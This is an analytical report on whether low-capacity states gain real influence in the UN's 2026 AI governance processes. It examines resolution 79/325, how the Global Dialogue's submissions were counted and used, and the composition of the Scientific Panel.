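# Participation without expertise in international AI consultations

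## What are international AI consultations, and what counts as influence?

An international consultation is a process in which an organisation collects views from governments, and often from companies, researchers and campaign groups, before someone settles a text or an agenda. Whoever settles it may or may not adopt those views. The largest consultation on artificial intelligence (AI) is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly United Nations meeting first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and the organisers received 1,532 written submissions beforehand, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the event. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, provides the Dialogue with a review of the research.

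Every UN member state may attend the Dialogue, and a delegation of one has the same formal standing as a delegation of thirty. But attending does not guarantee epistemic influence, which is the power to affect which questions people ask, what counts as evidence, and which findings or concepts they accept. A low-capacity state has few specialists, small delegations and little research infrastructure in the field under discussion. Such a state can be present while others decide which questions matter and which answers are sound.

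### What resolution 79/325 set up

States created both bodies through General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025 to carry out a promise in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members on digital technology. Under the resolution, titled *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the Panel's main job is to write an annual summary report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so none of them speaks for a government. The Panel may also issue thematic briefs and consult outside experts informally. Its two Co-Chairs report to the Assembly up to twice a year and hear states' views.

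The Dialogue has the looser task of giving governments and other interested parties a place to discuss cooperation and share experience on seven topics: safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, the wider social and cultural implications of AI, the compatibility of different countries' rules, human rights, transparency and oversight, and open software, data and models. It meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each session, one from a developing and one from a developed country. They choose the main topics and write the summary.

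The link between the bodies runs mostly one way. The Panel must present its annual report at the Dialogue, but no clause obliges it to answer questions that delegations raise there. The Panel did promise, in its Preliminary Report of July 2026, to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account, and said it was ready for new tasks from member states (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), calls the two processes distinct but linked by design. That is a fair description of their schedules, but a state that wants the Panel to study something can only ask. States collectively have more influence through the Assembly, which can reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Compact in its 82nd session, giving them a say in whether the Panel continues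 but not in the wording of its reports.

The resolution's most concrete help for poorer countries is with travel. States encouraged governments, companies and foundations to pay for it through voluntary contributions. The UN lists three foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry as the contributors for the first Dialogue. Under the resolution, UN agencies should also consider the two bodies' work when they plan training and assistance. The resolution does not provide small delegations with advisers for the talks.

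### The 118 countries, and the processes around the Dialogue

The Dialogue joined several existing international efforts on AI. In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted the first global ethical framework for AI, the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Between 2022 and 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, drafted a binding Framework Convention on AI that countries outside Europe may join. Governments and companies have also issued non-binding declarations at a series of AI summits, starting at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and then in Seoul in 2024. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, reviews research on general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report and also co-chairs the UN Panel.

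In *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group convened in 2023, examined which of the 193 UN member states were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. These were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most countries, 118 in total, were party to none. These were 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern Europe. Every state in the group of Western European and other states was party to at least one.

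The count is narrower than people usually suggest when they quote it. A country counted as a party only if its government had endorsed the relevant document, and membership of the European Union or African Union did not qualify on its own. The sample left out UN instruments and purely regional ones. It also included the G7, which has only seven member countries, so a good part of the exclusion follows from which groups were sampled. Some of the 118 excluded countries were technically strong. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, published draft slides that put nine of them among the top 60 AI nations. The figure shows which governments' endorsement the organisers of early AI diplomacy sought, and is poor evidence about who could have contributed.

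The count of 118 countries outside all seven initiatives no longer describes who attends international AI discussions. The other 75 states were party to at least one initiative, so even if all of them went to Geneva in July 2026, at least 88 of the 118 must have gone too (assuming that all 163 delegations came from UN member states). Smaller groups have also opened a little. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions at the G7 summit it hosted that summer. The Panel's report of the same month still describes 118 countries as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That was out of date within a week if it refers to attendance. It might still be true of influence, but a count of signatures can't show whether it is.

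### Consulting, assessing and negotiating

Influence works differently depending on what kind of process a state has joined, and the UN's AI machinery contains three.

In a consultation, the convener controls the drafting. The Dialogue ends with a summary that the UN describes as the Co-Chairs' own observations, "not a negotiated outcome document". The UN argues that this design lets every country take part on an equal footing, free of the constraints of formal negotiation. The argument has some merit, since a delegation of two cannot follow several drafting groups at once. But it also means that no participant can block a sentence. The 2026 Co-Chairs listed human rights among four areas of emerging convergence. *Dialogue as Governance* (*EJIL: Talk!*, 2026) points out that the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for 134 developing countries, did not mention human rights.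 The Co-Chairs may still have been right about the convergence, since Uruguay, a member of the group, invoked human rights law in its own statement. But if the group had objected, it would have had no procedure for removing the line. Influence in a consultation therefore means persuading the drafters, preferably early and in words they can reuse.

An assessment body, such as the UN Panel or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), reviews existing research for governments and does none of its own. No state can simply ask the UN Panel for a finding, because its members kept full discretion over what went into their report. Influence has to come through the people who write the report, the questions they take up and the studies available to them. The available studies matter a good deal because the Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it found that most evidence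 on the impacts of AI comes from high-income, English-language settings. A health ministry that has used a diagnostic tool for ten years but published no study of it has little to offer such a body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a tension between governments' trust, which depends on institutions responding to their priorities, and scientific credibility, which depends on freedom to publish findings that governments may not welcome. Giving states more control increases their trust at some risk to scientific credibility.

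In a negotiation states bargain over wording, and influence comes from being able to withhold consent. States negotiated Resolution 79/325 this way, and changes to one clause narrowed its scope. In the second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" only described the commitments in the Global Digital Compact. In the third revision, of 24 June 2025, it described the focus of the resolution itself. The fourth revision, of 17 July, extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and states adopted that version. A year later the Panel left military AI out of its report and cited the clause as the reason.

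In 2024, the advisory body named the use of AI in armed conflict as one of the topics that mattered to certain regions but rarely reached the agendas of the major initiatives. Once the clause excluding it was in place, no submission to the Dialogue could bring it back. The seven topics were also fixed. The Co-Chairs grouped them into four clusters for Geneva, and the UN said explicitly that this did not reopen them. Negotiators had therefore already set the scope of the consultation, and a state that waited until then to take part was too late to change it. The boundary between consultation and negotiation may shift again, because the resolution requires the Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings", which is a step towards negotiation.

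### Three kinds of expertise

"Lack of expertise" usually means lack of engineers, but a delegation needs at least two other kinds of knowledge.

Technical expertise is the ability to test claims about an AI system, for example by running an evaluation or noticing that a reassuring safety result rests on data the developer chose. The Panel judged that most countries, including many advanced economies, cannot assess the most capable models. The result is a technical asymmetry, in which participants with more data, computing power, specialists or access to systems can check claims that others must take on trust. This gap exists between companies and governments as well as between rich and poor states.

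Legal and drafting expertise means knowing what a phrase commits people to and when it will be too late to change it. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly "requests" the Secretary-General to arrange staff support for the two bodies, within existing resources, but only "encourages" donors to pay for travel. A diplomat who misses the difference may wrongly believe that travel funding is secure. Some states with hardly any AI researchers have very good treaty lawyers, so a state's capacity in one field is a poor guide to its capacity in the other.

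Another kind of knowledge is about how a system works in local conditions. The Panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile-money platforms in local languages, where safeguards against misuse may not fit the way people use the technology. It also describes a case in India, where AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. Patients kept their sight because an existing care network made sure they were treated after screening. An engineer measuring the software's accuracy in a laboratory would have no reason to ask about that network.

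Low-capacity states are likely to have plenty of this third kind, but it is the hardest to use. Assessment bodies work from studies, so someone with technical training has to turn an official's account of what goes wrong in a district hospital into that kind of evidence, and someone who can draft has to get the result into a text. A state short of both kinds of people may have no effect on the text, even when its officials know something that nobody else in the room knows.

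### Four tests of influence

The UN's own standard for inclusion is more demanding than attendance. It means, on the UN's account, a real opportunity to contribute and "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". That is a reasonable start, but "reflected" can cover anything from a polite mention to a change in the rules. Four more exact questions do better:

1. Did the state get its question asked? Agendas, terms of reference and chapter outlines hold the answer.
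2. Did its finding or concept enter the text? This takes a comparison of wording from draft to draft.
3. Did it change what counts as evidence, so that assessors now accept a kind of study, source or language that they used to set aside?
4. Did it gain a right to block or check claims, such as a vote on the text, a formal review, or access to the data behind a finding?

A state can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Developing countries as a group have a fair claim to passing the first. The advisory body's 2024 list of neglected topics also included access to computing power and the development of AI capacity, and a year later both were in the Dialogue's mandate. On the third test, there have been more calls for change than actual changes so far. According to a report published by the Global Network Initiative, the moderator of an event on inclusive AI governance argued that new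 norms require "rethinking what counts as evidence", but assessors are not yet required to act on such calls.

The resolution gives least on the fourth. During the drafting in 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a separate advisory council that could add dissenting footnotes to the Panel's report, amend its language by a two-thirds majority and approve the final version. States did not adopt anything like it. They may comment on the Panel's work in the Assembly, but their comments are not binding. It is unclear whether such a council would have helped low-capacity states, since amending the report requires someone who can tell a weak finding from an unwelcome one, and a two-thirds rule could leave small states outvoted as easily as protected.

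The tests are also easy to pass by accident. An idea may appear in a final text because fifty others asked for it, or because it was there from the beginning. To see how to trace an idea, suppose that a landlocked state of three million people files a submission to the Dialogue. It reports that fraudsters are using cloned voices in the country's main language to empty mobile-money accounts, and it asks that safety tests cover such languages. The next document to check is the Co-Chairs' note on themes (the real 2026 version is the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*). In this invented case, the note lists "linguistic" implications as a topic for discussion, but that word was already in resolution 79/325, so it isn't evidence of the state's influence. The state's one delegate then speaks for three minutes in the hall. The Co-Chairs' summary mentions divides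 in data and skills but not voice fraud.

Some months later the Panel issues a brief with a paragraph on voice fraud in languages that have little digital text. It cites a university study from a neighbouring country and concludes that evaluators should test in those languages. The Panel has taken up the question and the concept is in the text, so the submission appears to pass the first two tests, provided that earlier drafts lacked the topic and the Panel's notes or timing point back to the submission. It fails the third because the brief relies on the university study and doesn't use the central bank's log of complaints. It fails the fourth because the state has no way to check a developer's claim that its safeguards now work in the language. Even the two passes would be in doubt if a G7 government had filed the same request in the same month.

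## Does the number of submissions affect the outcome?

In the spring of 2026 the Dialogue's Co-Chairs invited anyone, from foreign ministries to private individuals, to send written views on what the Geneva meeting should do. The United Nations counts 1,532 "unique" submissions, but an announcer at the opening session said there were about 1,600, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Duplicates or late submissions may explain the gap. The call closed on 30 April, but a joint submission from a Delhi research centre and an alliance of companies and campaigners (CCG and GNI, 2026) has the date 7 May in its file name.

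UN officials have since treated the total as proof of breadth. In a June 2026 notice, the United Nations (2026) credited the submissions with "grounding the process in broad and diverse perspectives". But the evidence suggests that the total had little effect on the Dialogue's conclusions. States had fixed the topics and the yearly timetable before anyone made a submission, and the Co-Chairs had proposed the headings before the call closed. The main conclusions in the Co-Chairs' Summary are also closer to governments' top priorities than to those of most other groups.

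### Who wrote, and on what form

More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other kind of contributor. The regional share is less striking than Aneja and Gupta (2026) find it in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, because the 108 states of Africa and of Asia and the Pacific make up 56% of the UN's membership, and more than three quarters of the world's people live in those regions. Asia also includes China, Japan and Singapore, so a regional share is a poor measure of how many low-capacity states took part.

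The most useful number would be how many governments made submissions. The UN doesn't give it in its FAQ, and neither does the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that helped to coordinate the meeting, in its press release about the results. The UN has put the submissions online, so anyone can count the ones from governments. Even if all 193 member states had written once each, governments would account for about one submission in eight.

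Each submission counts once, however many people or organisations are behind it, and an organisation can sign more than one. GPD's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026) carries the names of six digital rights groups. Two of them, the Media Foundation for West Africa and Paradigm Initiative, also signed the submission of the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026). The South Centre (2026), a research body that developing countries run jointly, sent one submission, and so did a single scholar, Bryson (2026), with *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*.

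Contributors filled in a standard form, which OECD (2026) reproduces with the answers of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. The form has a section for details about the sender, followed by eleven substantive questions. Ten are open, with a limit of 300 words each, so nobody could write more than 3,000 words in total. They cover matters such as what would make the first Dialogue a success, how gaps in governance affect the sender's country, which voices are missing, and what existing initiatives the Dialogue should build on. The other question is a list of the seven topics in resolution 79/325, from which contributors could choose up to four.

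The word limit stops a large organisation from overwhelming the secretariat with long submissions, and it lets an official in a small ministry complete the form in a day or two. It also keeps the reading just about feasible, though 1,532 full-length forms would still total 4.6 million words, which would take one fast reader about 300 hours.

The word limit can't equalise the material that respondents have to draw on. The OECD's answers link to more than twenty of its own definitions, databases and reports. It suggests that the Dialogue draw on its definition of an "AI system" and its common framework for reporting AI incidents, so that governments use the same terms. A drafter can copy a definition directly from there. A ministry with no published work on AI has the same 300 words but no work of its own to link to. In its answer on missing voices, the OECD acknowledges that meaningful participation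 "requires the capacity and knowledge to engage".

### What contributors asked for, and what came out

According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group of contributors to place capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored well, as did the social, economic and cultural implications of AI.

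Contributors ticked up to four topics and were not asked to rank them, so "first" in these rankings presumably means "ticked most often". A topic that nearly everyone regards as their fourth concern can therefore rank above one that a minority thinks desperately urgent. The difference between governments and other contributors is probably real, but the figures are weak evidence of how strongly anyone held a view.

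More than 500 submissions, about a third, called for the process to continue beyond July. The ITU presents this as an area of consensus. A third is short of consensus, though it is a lot for a point that the form did not directly raise. The Dialogue was already a yearly meeting, so the submitters were asking for something states had already granted, unless they meant more work between the meetings.

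The four themes of the Geneva programme have a similar history. The Co-Chairs invited views by letter on 18 March. In April, with the call still open, they published a draft note proposing four thematic clusters. CCG and GNI record that the note came out after the form, so they had to explain their choices under the form's headings while endorsing the new ones in the note.

The clusters regrouped the resolution's seven topics. Capacity-building was paired with open software and data, safety with the compatibility of national rules, and human rights with transparency and oversight, while social and economic implications had their own cluster. Capacity-building and safety would have been included regardless of the submission counts. The UN says the clusters are based on feedback from member states. Governments had a separate channel for that feedback. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue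 on AI Governance* mentions that the Co-Chairs were holding intergovernmental consultations at the same time. A low share of submissions from governments therefore understates how much they were heard.

Submissions may have had more effect on the subtopics and guiding questions, which the UN says it developed through consultations and exchanges with states, UN bodies and others. Showing this would require finding a question that is in the final note but not in the April draft, and that matches something contributors had written.

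The Co-Chairs published their Summary on 8 September 2026. It runs to 18 pages and, as the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out, it names four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
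- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Capacity-building, the governments' first choice, takes up one area and part of another. Most other groups chose safety first, but the word appears in none of the areas. Risk appears as a qualification to the promise of AI, and harm appears in connection with children.

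The Summary matches what governments ticked, but we can't tell from that alone whether the ticks influenced it. Governments may have outvoted everyone else, though several other explanations fit just as well. The Co-Chairs were summarising what people said in Geneva, where, as EJIL: Talk! observes, access to AI technology was the recurring theme of the statements. They were also looking for convergence, and states can more easily agree that poorer countries need investment than agree on how to test a powerful model. Work on capacity-building was also already under way. By the opening day, more than 20 states had nominated centres for the Secretary-General's planned network on it.

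Child protection is the theme that is hardest to explain by the number of submissions. No box on the form mentioned children, but according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the theme stands out in the Summary. Contributors could have raised it under the question on missing issues, and some probably did. But Secretary-General António Guterres also devoted a long passage of his opening speech to it and called for an AI Child Safety Pledge. His speech is at least as likely as the submissions to have made the theme prominent.

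Civil society, the group that wrote most, had clear requests for the Summary. On 31 July five coalitions published theirs in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing AI, a call for prohibitions or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance, and an acknowledgement that international human rights law already applies to AI. The four areas include neither the precautionary approach nor the prohibitions. On human rights the coalitions got part of what they wanted, but the wording is weaker, since telling people to "consider" rights is advice rather than a statement of an existing legal obligation. Any such requests reported elsewhere in the Summary would count only as views that somebody expressed, which is a lower status than convergence.

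### The complaint about how the Co-Chairs used the inputs

Two days after the meeting began, campaigners, academics and officials met in Geneva. Some of them asked how the organisers selected contributors and used their inputs, and several civil society organisations said they had had no chance to engage. The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* quotes a description of some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". A Global Network Initiative report on the wider event also concluded that the process was not transparent enough about how input shapes outcomes. Aneja and Gupta, who otherwise praised the call's openness, found it unclear how the organisers would use the suggestions.

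Both Co-Chairs attended the session, but they spoke before these complaints came up and responded to other criticisms. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia acknowledged the criticism that the organisers could not accommodate every member state, and pointed to efforts to pay for travel. Egriselda López of El Salvador accepted that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers, and urged people to organise to bring them in next time. The organisers come closest to a reply in the UN's FAQ, where they say that responses on what would make the Dialogue a success "helped shape the agenda and the 2026 Co-Chairs' approach". They do not say which responses did so, or how the agenda would have differed without them.

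Public information about what happened to each proposal matters more for a low-capacity state than for a large one. A government with thirty diplomats can call the secretariat to find out, while a government with only one has to decide from public documents whether filling in the next form is worth two days of that person's time.

### How the choice of count changes the winner

The UN and ITU have reported shares of all submissions, rankings by group and the preferences of governments, and these measures can give different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, a consultation receives 200 submissions, including one from each of 20 governments, and each submission names one top priority.

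| Group (invented) | Submissions | Human rights | Safety | Capacity-building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 100 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Academics | 40 | 10 | 22 | 8 |
| Companies | 40 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Governments | 20 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 85 | 72 | 43 |

An organiser could accurately report any of three topics as the winner, depending on how submissions are counted. If every submission counts equally, human rights comes first with 85. If every group has one vote, safety comes first, because academics and companies both favour it and no other topic leads in more than one group. If only states count, with one vote each, capacity-building comes first by 15 to 5.

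The first result is also fragile. If 30 of the civil society groups that favour human rights sent one joint text instead of 30 separate ones, human rights would drop from 85 to 56 and safety would take the lead, even though nobody had changed their mind. The real coalitions in the 2026 consultation did send joint texts, which reduced their weight on a simple count.

None of these methods is the correct one. Counting by state suits a process in which governments will eventually negotiate, and it keeps large countries from outweighing small ones, but it hides disagreement within countries. The result of counting by group depends on who defines the groups. In its submission, the Global South Alliance (GSA, 2026) objected to the organisers' grouping and asked them to separate civil society from the broader "non-state stakeholder" category, since a campaign group and a technology company do not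 have equal power. In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed open submissions with "explicit balance targets". Such targets would at least oblige organisers to say in advance whose voices they mean to balance.

### Attendance figures

Published figures for the meeting itself differ by a factor of almost two. Tammsaar gave one number at the opening and a much lower one two days later. The German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung published a third in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

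| Who gave the figure | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, FAQ | over 3,000 | 163 |
| EJIL: Talk! | more than 4,200 | nearly 170 |
| FES | around 4,000 | more than 170 |
| Tammsaar, 6 July | nearly 4,000 | none given |
| Tammsaar, 8 July | 2,200 | over 100 |

An EJIL: Talk! post by legal scholars cites the UN's FAQ, which now gives the lower figure. Some of these numbers may count registrations and others attendees, but none of the sources explains the difference. The number of countries matters most for judging the participation of poorer states. A count of 163 delegations means 30 member states stayed away, while "over 100" could mean that up to 90 did. None of the figures shows how many people each delegation had, which would be a better indication of who could follow two thematic discussions running in parallel.

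### How other consultations handled the count

The European Commission's 2020 consultation on its AI White Paper, a policy document that preceded the EU's AI Act, drew a similar number of responses. In the memorandum attached to its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission counted 1,215 contributions: 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society, 152 from academic and research bodies, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. The Commission's internal rules also call for a published synopsis of what respondents said and how officials used it, which is something like what contributors to the Dialogue were asking for. But the EU's numbers don't prove that the responses influenced the proposal. The White Paper had already proposed concentrating binding rules on high-risk uses, and the Commission's later proposal did so.

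UNESCO, by contrast, had a group of 24 experts draft its ethics Recommendation before it asked the public to comment on the text in mid-2020. Tens of thousands of comments arrived, the experts revised the draft, and governments negotiated the wording in 2021. Contributors could compare the two drafts to see whether the sentences they had commented on had changed. The Dialogue's contributors named priorities for a meeting, so they had much less to compare.

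Naming the states that respond also makes a difference, because it shows which ones did not. In 2024, at the General Assembly's request, the Secretary-General collected governments' views on autonomous weapons and published them state by state in his report. Human Rights Watch counted 58 submissions, some of them joint, from more than 73 countries. About 120 states did not write, which the number of submissions alone could not show. But here again the conclusion came before the consultation, since the Secretary-General ended his report by calling for a binding treaty by 2026, as he had already done in 2023.

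### What research on public comments shows

The best evidence on whether numbers matter comes from the United States, where federal agencies must publish most proposed rules, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied about 30 such rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Agencies appeared to move rules towards the wishes of business commenters but not those of other commenters. The design can't fully separate persuasion from coincidence, since an agency may already have been leaning towards a change that businesses then requested.

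In *Lost in the Flood?* (2020), Steven Balla and colleagues studied mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets its supporters to send identical or nearly identical messages. They examined more than 1,000 campaigns across 22 rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency and found that the final rules generally did not match the changes the campaigns had requested.

It is unclear how far the American findings carry over to the UN. An American agency has a legal duty to respond to comments, and a court can strike down its rule if it ignores an important one. If large numbers achieve little even there, they would probably achieve less with Co-Chairs who owe contributors no answer. But the agency also has to defend its rule with evidence, which gives it a reason to discount headcounts. The Co-Chairs were writing a political summary and wanted the process to look legitimate, so a request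 from a third of the contributors might well impress them. On balance, the American findings give a low-capacity state more reason to work on the content of one submission than to organise fifty copies of it. They don't show that a good submission from a poor country would get the same hearing as one from an industry association.

### AI-written submissions

Submission counts were unreliable before language models existed. When the US Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had generated 7.7 million with simple software, and a campaign funded by broadband companies had filed 8.5 million, mostly under the names of people who had not consented.

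Identical wording gave many of those comments away, but language models can vary the wording. In a 2019 experiment, the student Max Weiss submitted 1,001 computer-generated comments to a US consultation on health insurance for the poor. They made up more than half of the comments received, and volunteers did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from comments written by people. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew his submissions. A present-day system can answer all ten questions on the Dialogue's form in a minute or two, in as many styles as the user likes, so a filter for "unique" submissions would let every version through.

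AI writing tools also clearly benefit poorer states. One official who works in Portuguese or Khmer can now produce 3,000 words of competent diplomatic English in an afternoon, which used to require help from a colleague or consultant. An AI-written submission may therefore come from a fake participant or from a real one who previously lacked the time to write, and counting submissions does not distinguish between them.

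Submissions from governments keep more of their value, because the UN can confirm with a state's mission in New York or Geneva that the text is genuine. Organisations with a public record are also fairly easy to check. Private individuals are the hardest to check, and any count that includes them will become less informative each year. Organisers will also be tempted to have a model read the submissions. That would save the 300 hours of reading, but a summary built around the most frequent themes tends to omit points that only one contributor raises, such as a failure that a single health ministry has seen in its own clinics.

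## Who sits on the expert panels, and does it change their findings?

Members of an expert panel help write its findings, while people who respond to a consultation can only ask others to take up a question. If low-capacity states have gained epistemic influence anywhere in the UN's new AI institutions, it is most likely on the Scientific Panel. Eight of its 40 members are African, and every UN regional group has seats. But the membership looks less diverse by where members work. The limited evidence suggests that the Panel's membership has affected which gaps it points out more than what it concludes about AI.

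### How the UN chose the 40 members

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and counted more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the Secretary-General's work on AI. Guterres announced a list of 40 names on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly then appointed all 40. According to IISD, their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

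The UN General Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, the Associated Press reported, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate objected that the UN should not dictate how to govern AI, although the Assembly had created the Panel by consensus less than six months earlier. Members voted on all the names together, so a government that wanted a different expert from its region could only accept or reject the whole list.

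The UN says it assessed candidates first on their expertise in AI and related fields. It then looked for a mix of disciplines, a balance of regions and of men and women (the Panel has 21 men and 19 women), and candidates from both developing and developed countries. It also gave "due consideration" to government nominees. The UN does not give weights for these criteria. Resolution 79/325 bars UN employees from serving and allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation, but it does not cap how many may work in the same country or industry.

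### Where the members come from and where they work

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists a country for each member and an employer for all but two. The table below sorts the members by UN regional group and compares nationality with place of work. The Western group includes Türkiye and Israel, as it does in UN elections.

| UN regional group | States in the group | Panel members | Work in own country | Work abroad | Institutions in both | Place not given |
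|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 193 | 40 | 21 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The Western group has 15% of the UN's member states but 37.5% of the panel's seats. If seats were proportional to the number of states, it would have six members and Africa would have eleven. But a selection based on publications alone would probably have produced a far more Western and Chinese panel, so the geographical criterion did make a difference.

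The effect is weaker for low-capacity states than for developing countries in general. Most of the Asian and Latin American members come from countries with substantial AI research, such as China, India, Singapore, South Korea and Brazil. Six members come from countries that the UN classes as least developed or that are very small: Ethiopia, Burkina Faso, Senegal, Uganda, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Only one of the six, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda, is listed with a post only in her own country. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches at Washington University in St. Louis. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde heads a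 company, CoastGIS, whose location isn't listed.

Seven members work in the United States, though the list identifies only two as American, and Co-Chair Maria Ressa of the Philippines also teaches at Columbia University. The nationality limit applies to a country's passport holders, while the affiliation limit applies to each university rather than to all of a country's universities combined.

Members who emigrated still add to their home countries' representation. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may know well what goes wrong with a model in Wolof, and may be better placed than a colleague in Dakar to win an argument about it. But the seat does less for the Senegalese state, because officials in Dakar gain no local specialist and the member's daily work, funding and colleagues are in a rich country. Thirty-seven countries have a national on the Panel and 156 do not. No member comes from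 a Pacific island state, Central Asia, Central America or any of Asia's least developed countries. The Panel has only 40 seats, so some gaps are unavoidable.

Sorting by main employer gives a more uniform picture:

| Main employer | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University | 26 | Makerere, Tokyo, Princeton, Pretoria |
| Large US technology company | 4 | Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce |
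| Other company | 3 | Sberbank, Multiverse Computing, CoastGIS |
| Public research body | 3 | CSIRO (Australia), AI Singapore, Zhejiang Lab |
| Non-profit or news organisation | 2 | PATH, Rappler |
| Not given | 2 | |

Nobody on the list is mainly a regulator, a district health official or a trade unionist. That is normal for a scientific body, but it leaves the Panel dependent on academics for practical local knowledge.

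### The dispute over a link to governments

States argued about most of this before the Panel existed. Tony Oweke, who represented the G77 in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute for the Council on Foreign Relations. The G77 wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link to the Panel for giving guidance on administration and governance. Richer states strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the Panel.

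*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a study by David Cash and colleagues of how research affects decisions on the environment and development, offers a useful way to think about such disputes. Cash and colleagues argued that an assessment's intended users must see it as credible, relevant and legitimate. A credible assessment has scientifically sound evidence and reasoning. A relevant one (their term was "salient") deals with decisions its users actually face. A legitimate one comes from a fair process that took account of the values and interests of those affected. These qualities often compete, because raising one can lower another, and an assessment that almost entirely lacks one tends to fail however well it does on the others.

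The best case for the G77's position rests on legitimacy and relevance. For a country with no national on the Panel and hardly any published research on AI, the one real asset at the UN is formal equality with other states, and a link between the Panel and governments would let the country use it. Governments also know which decisions are coming, and a ministry that helped to frame a question is more likely to trust and use the answer. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, offer precedents. In both, a plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure, and governments help to define the questions and review drafts. The Panel has no plenary, and its two Co-Chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write its rules and then administer them.

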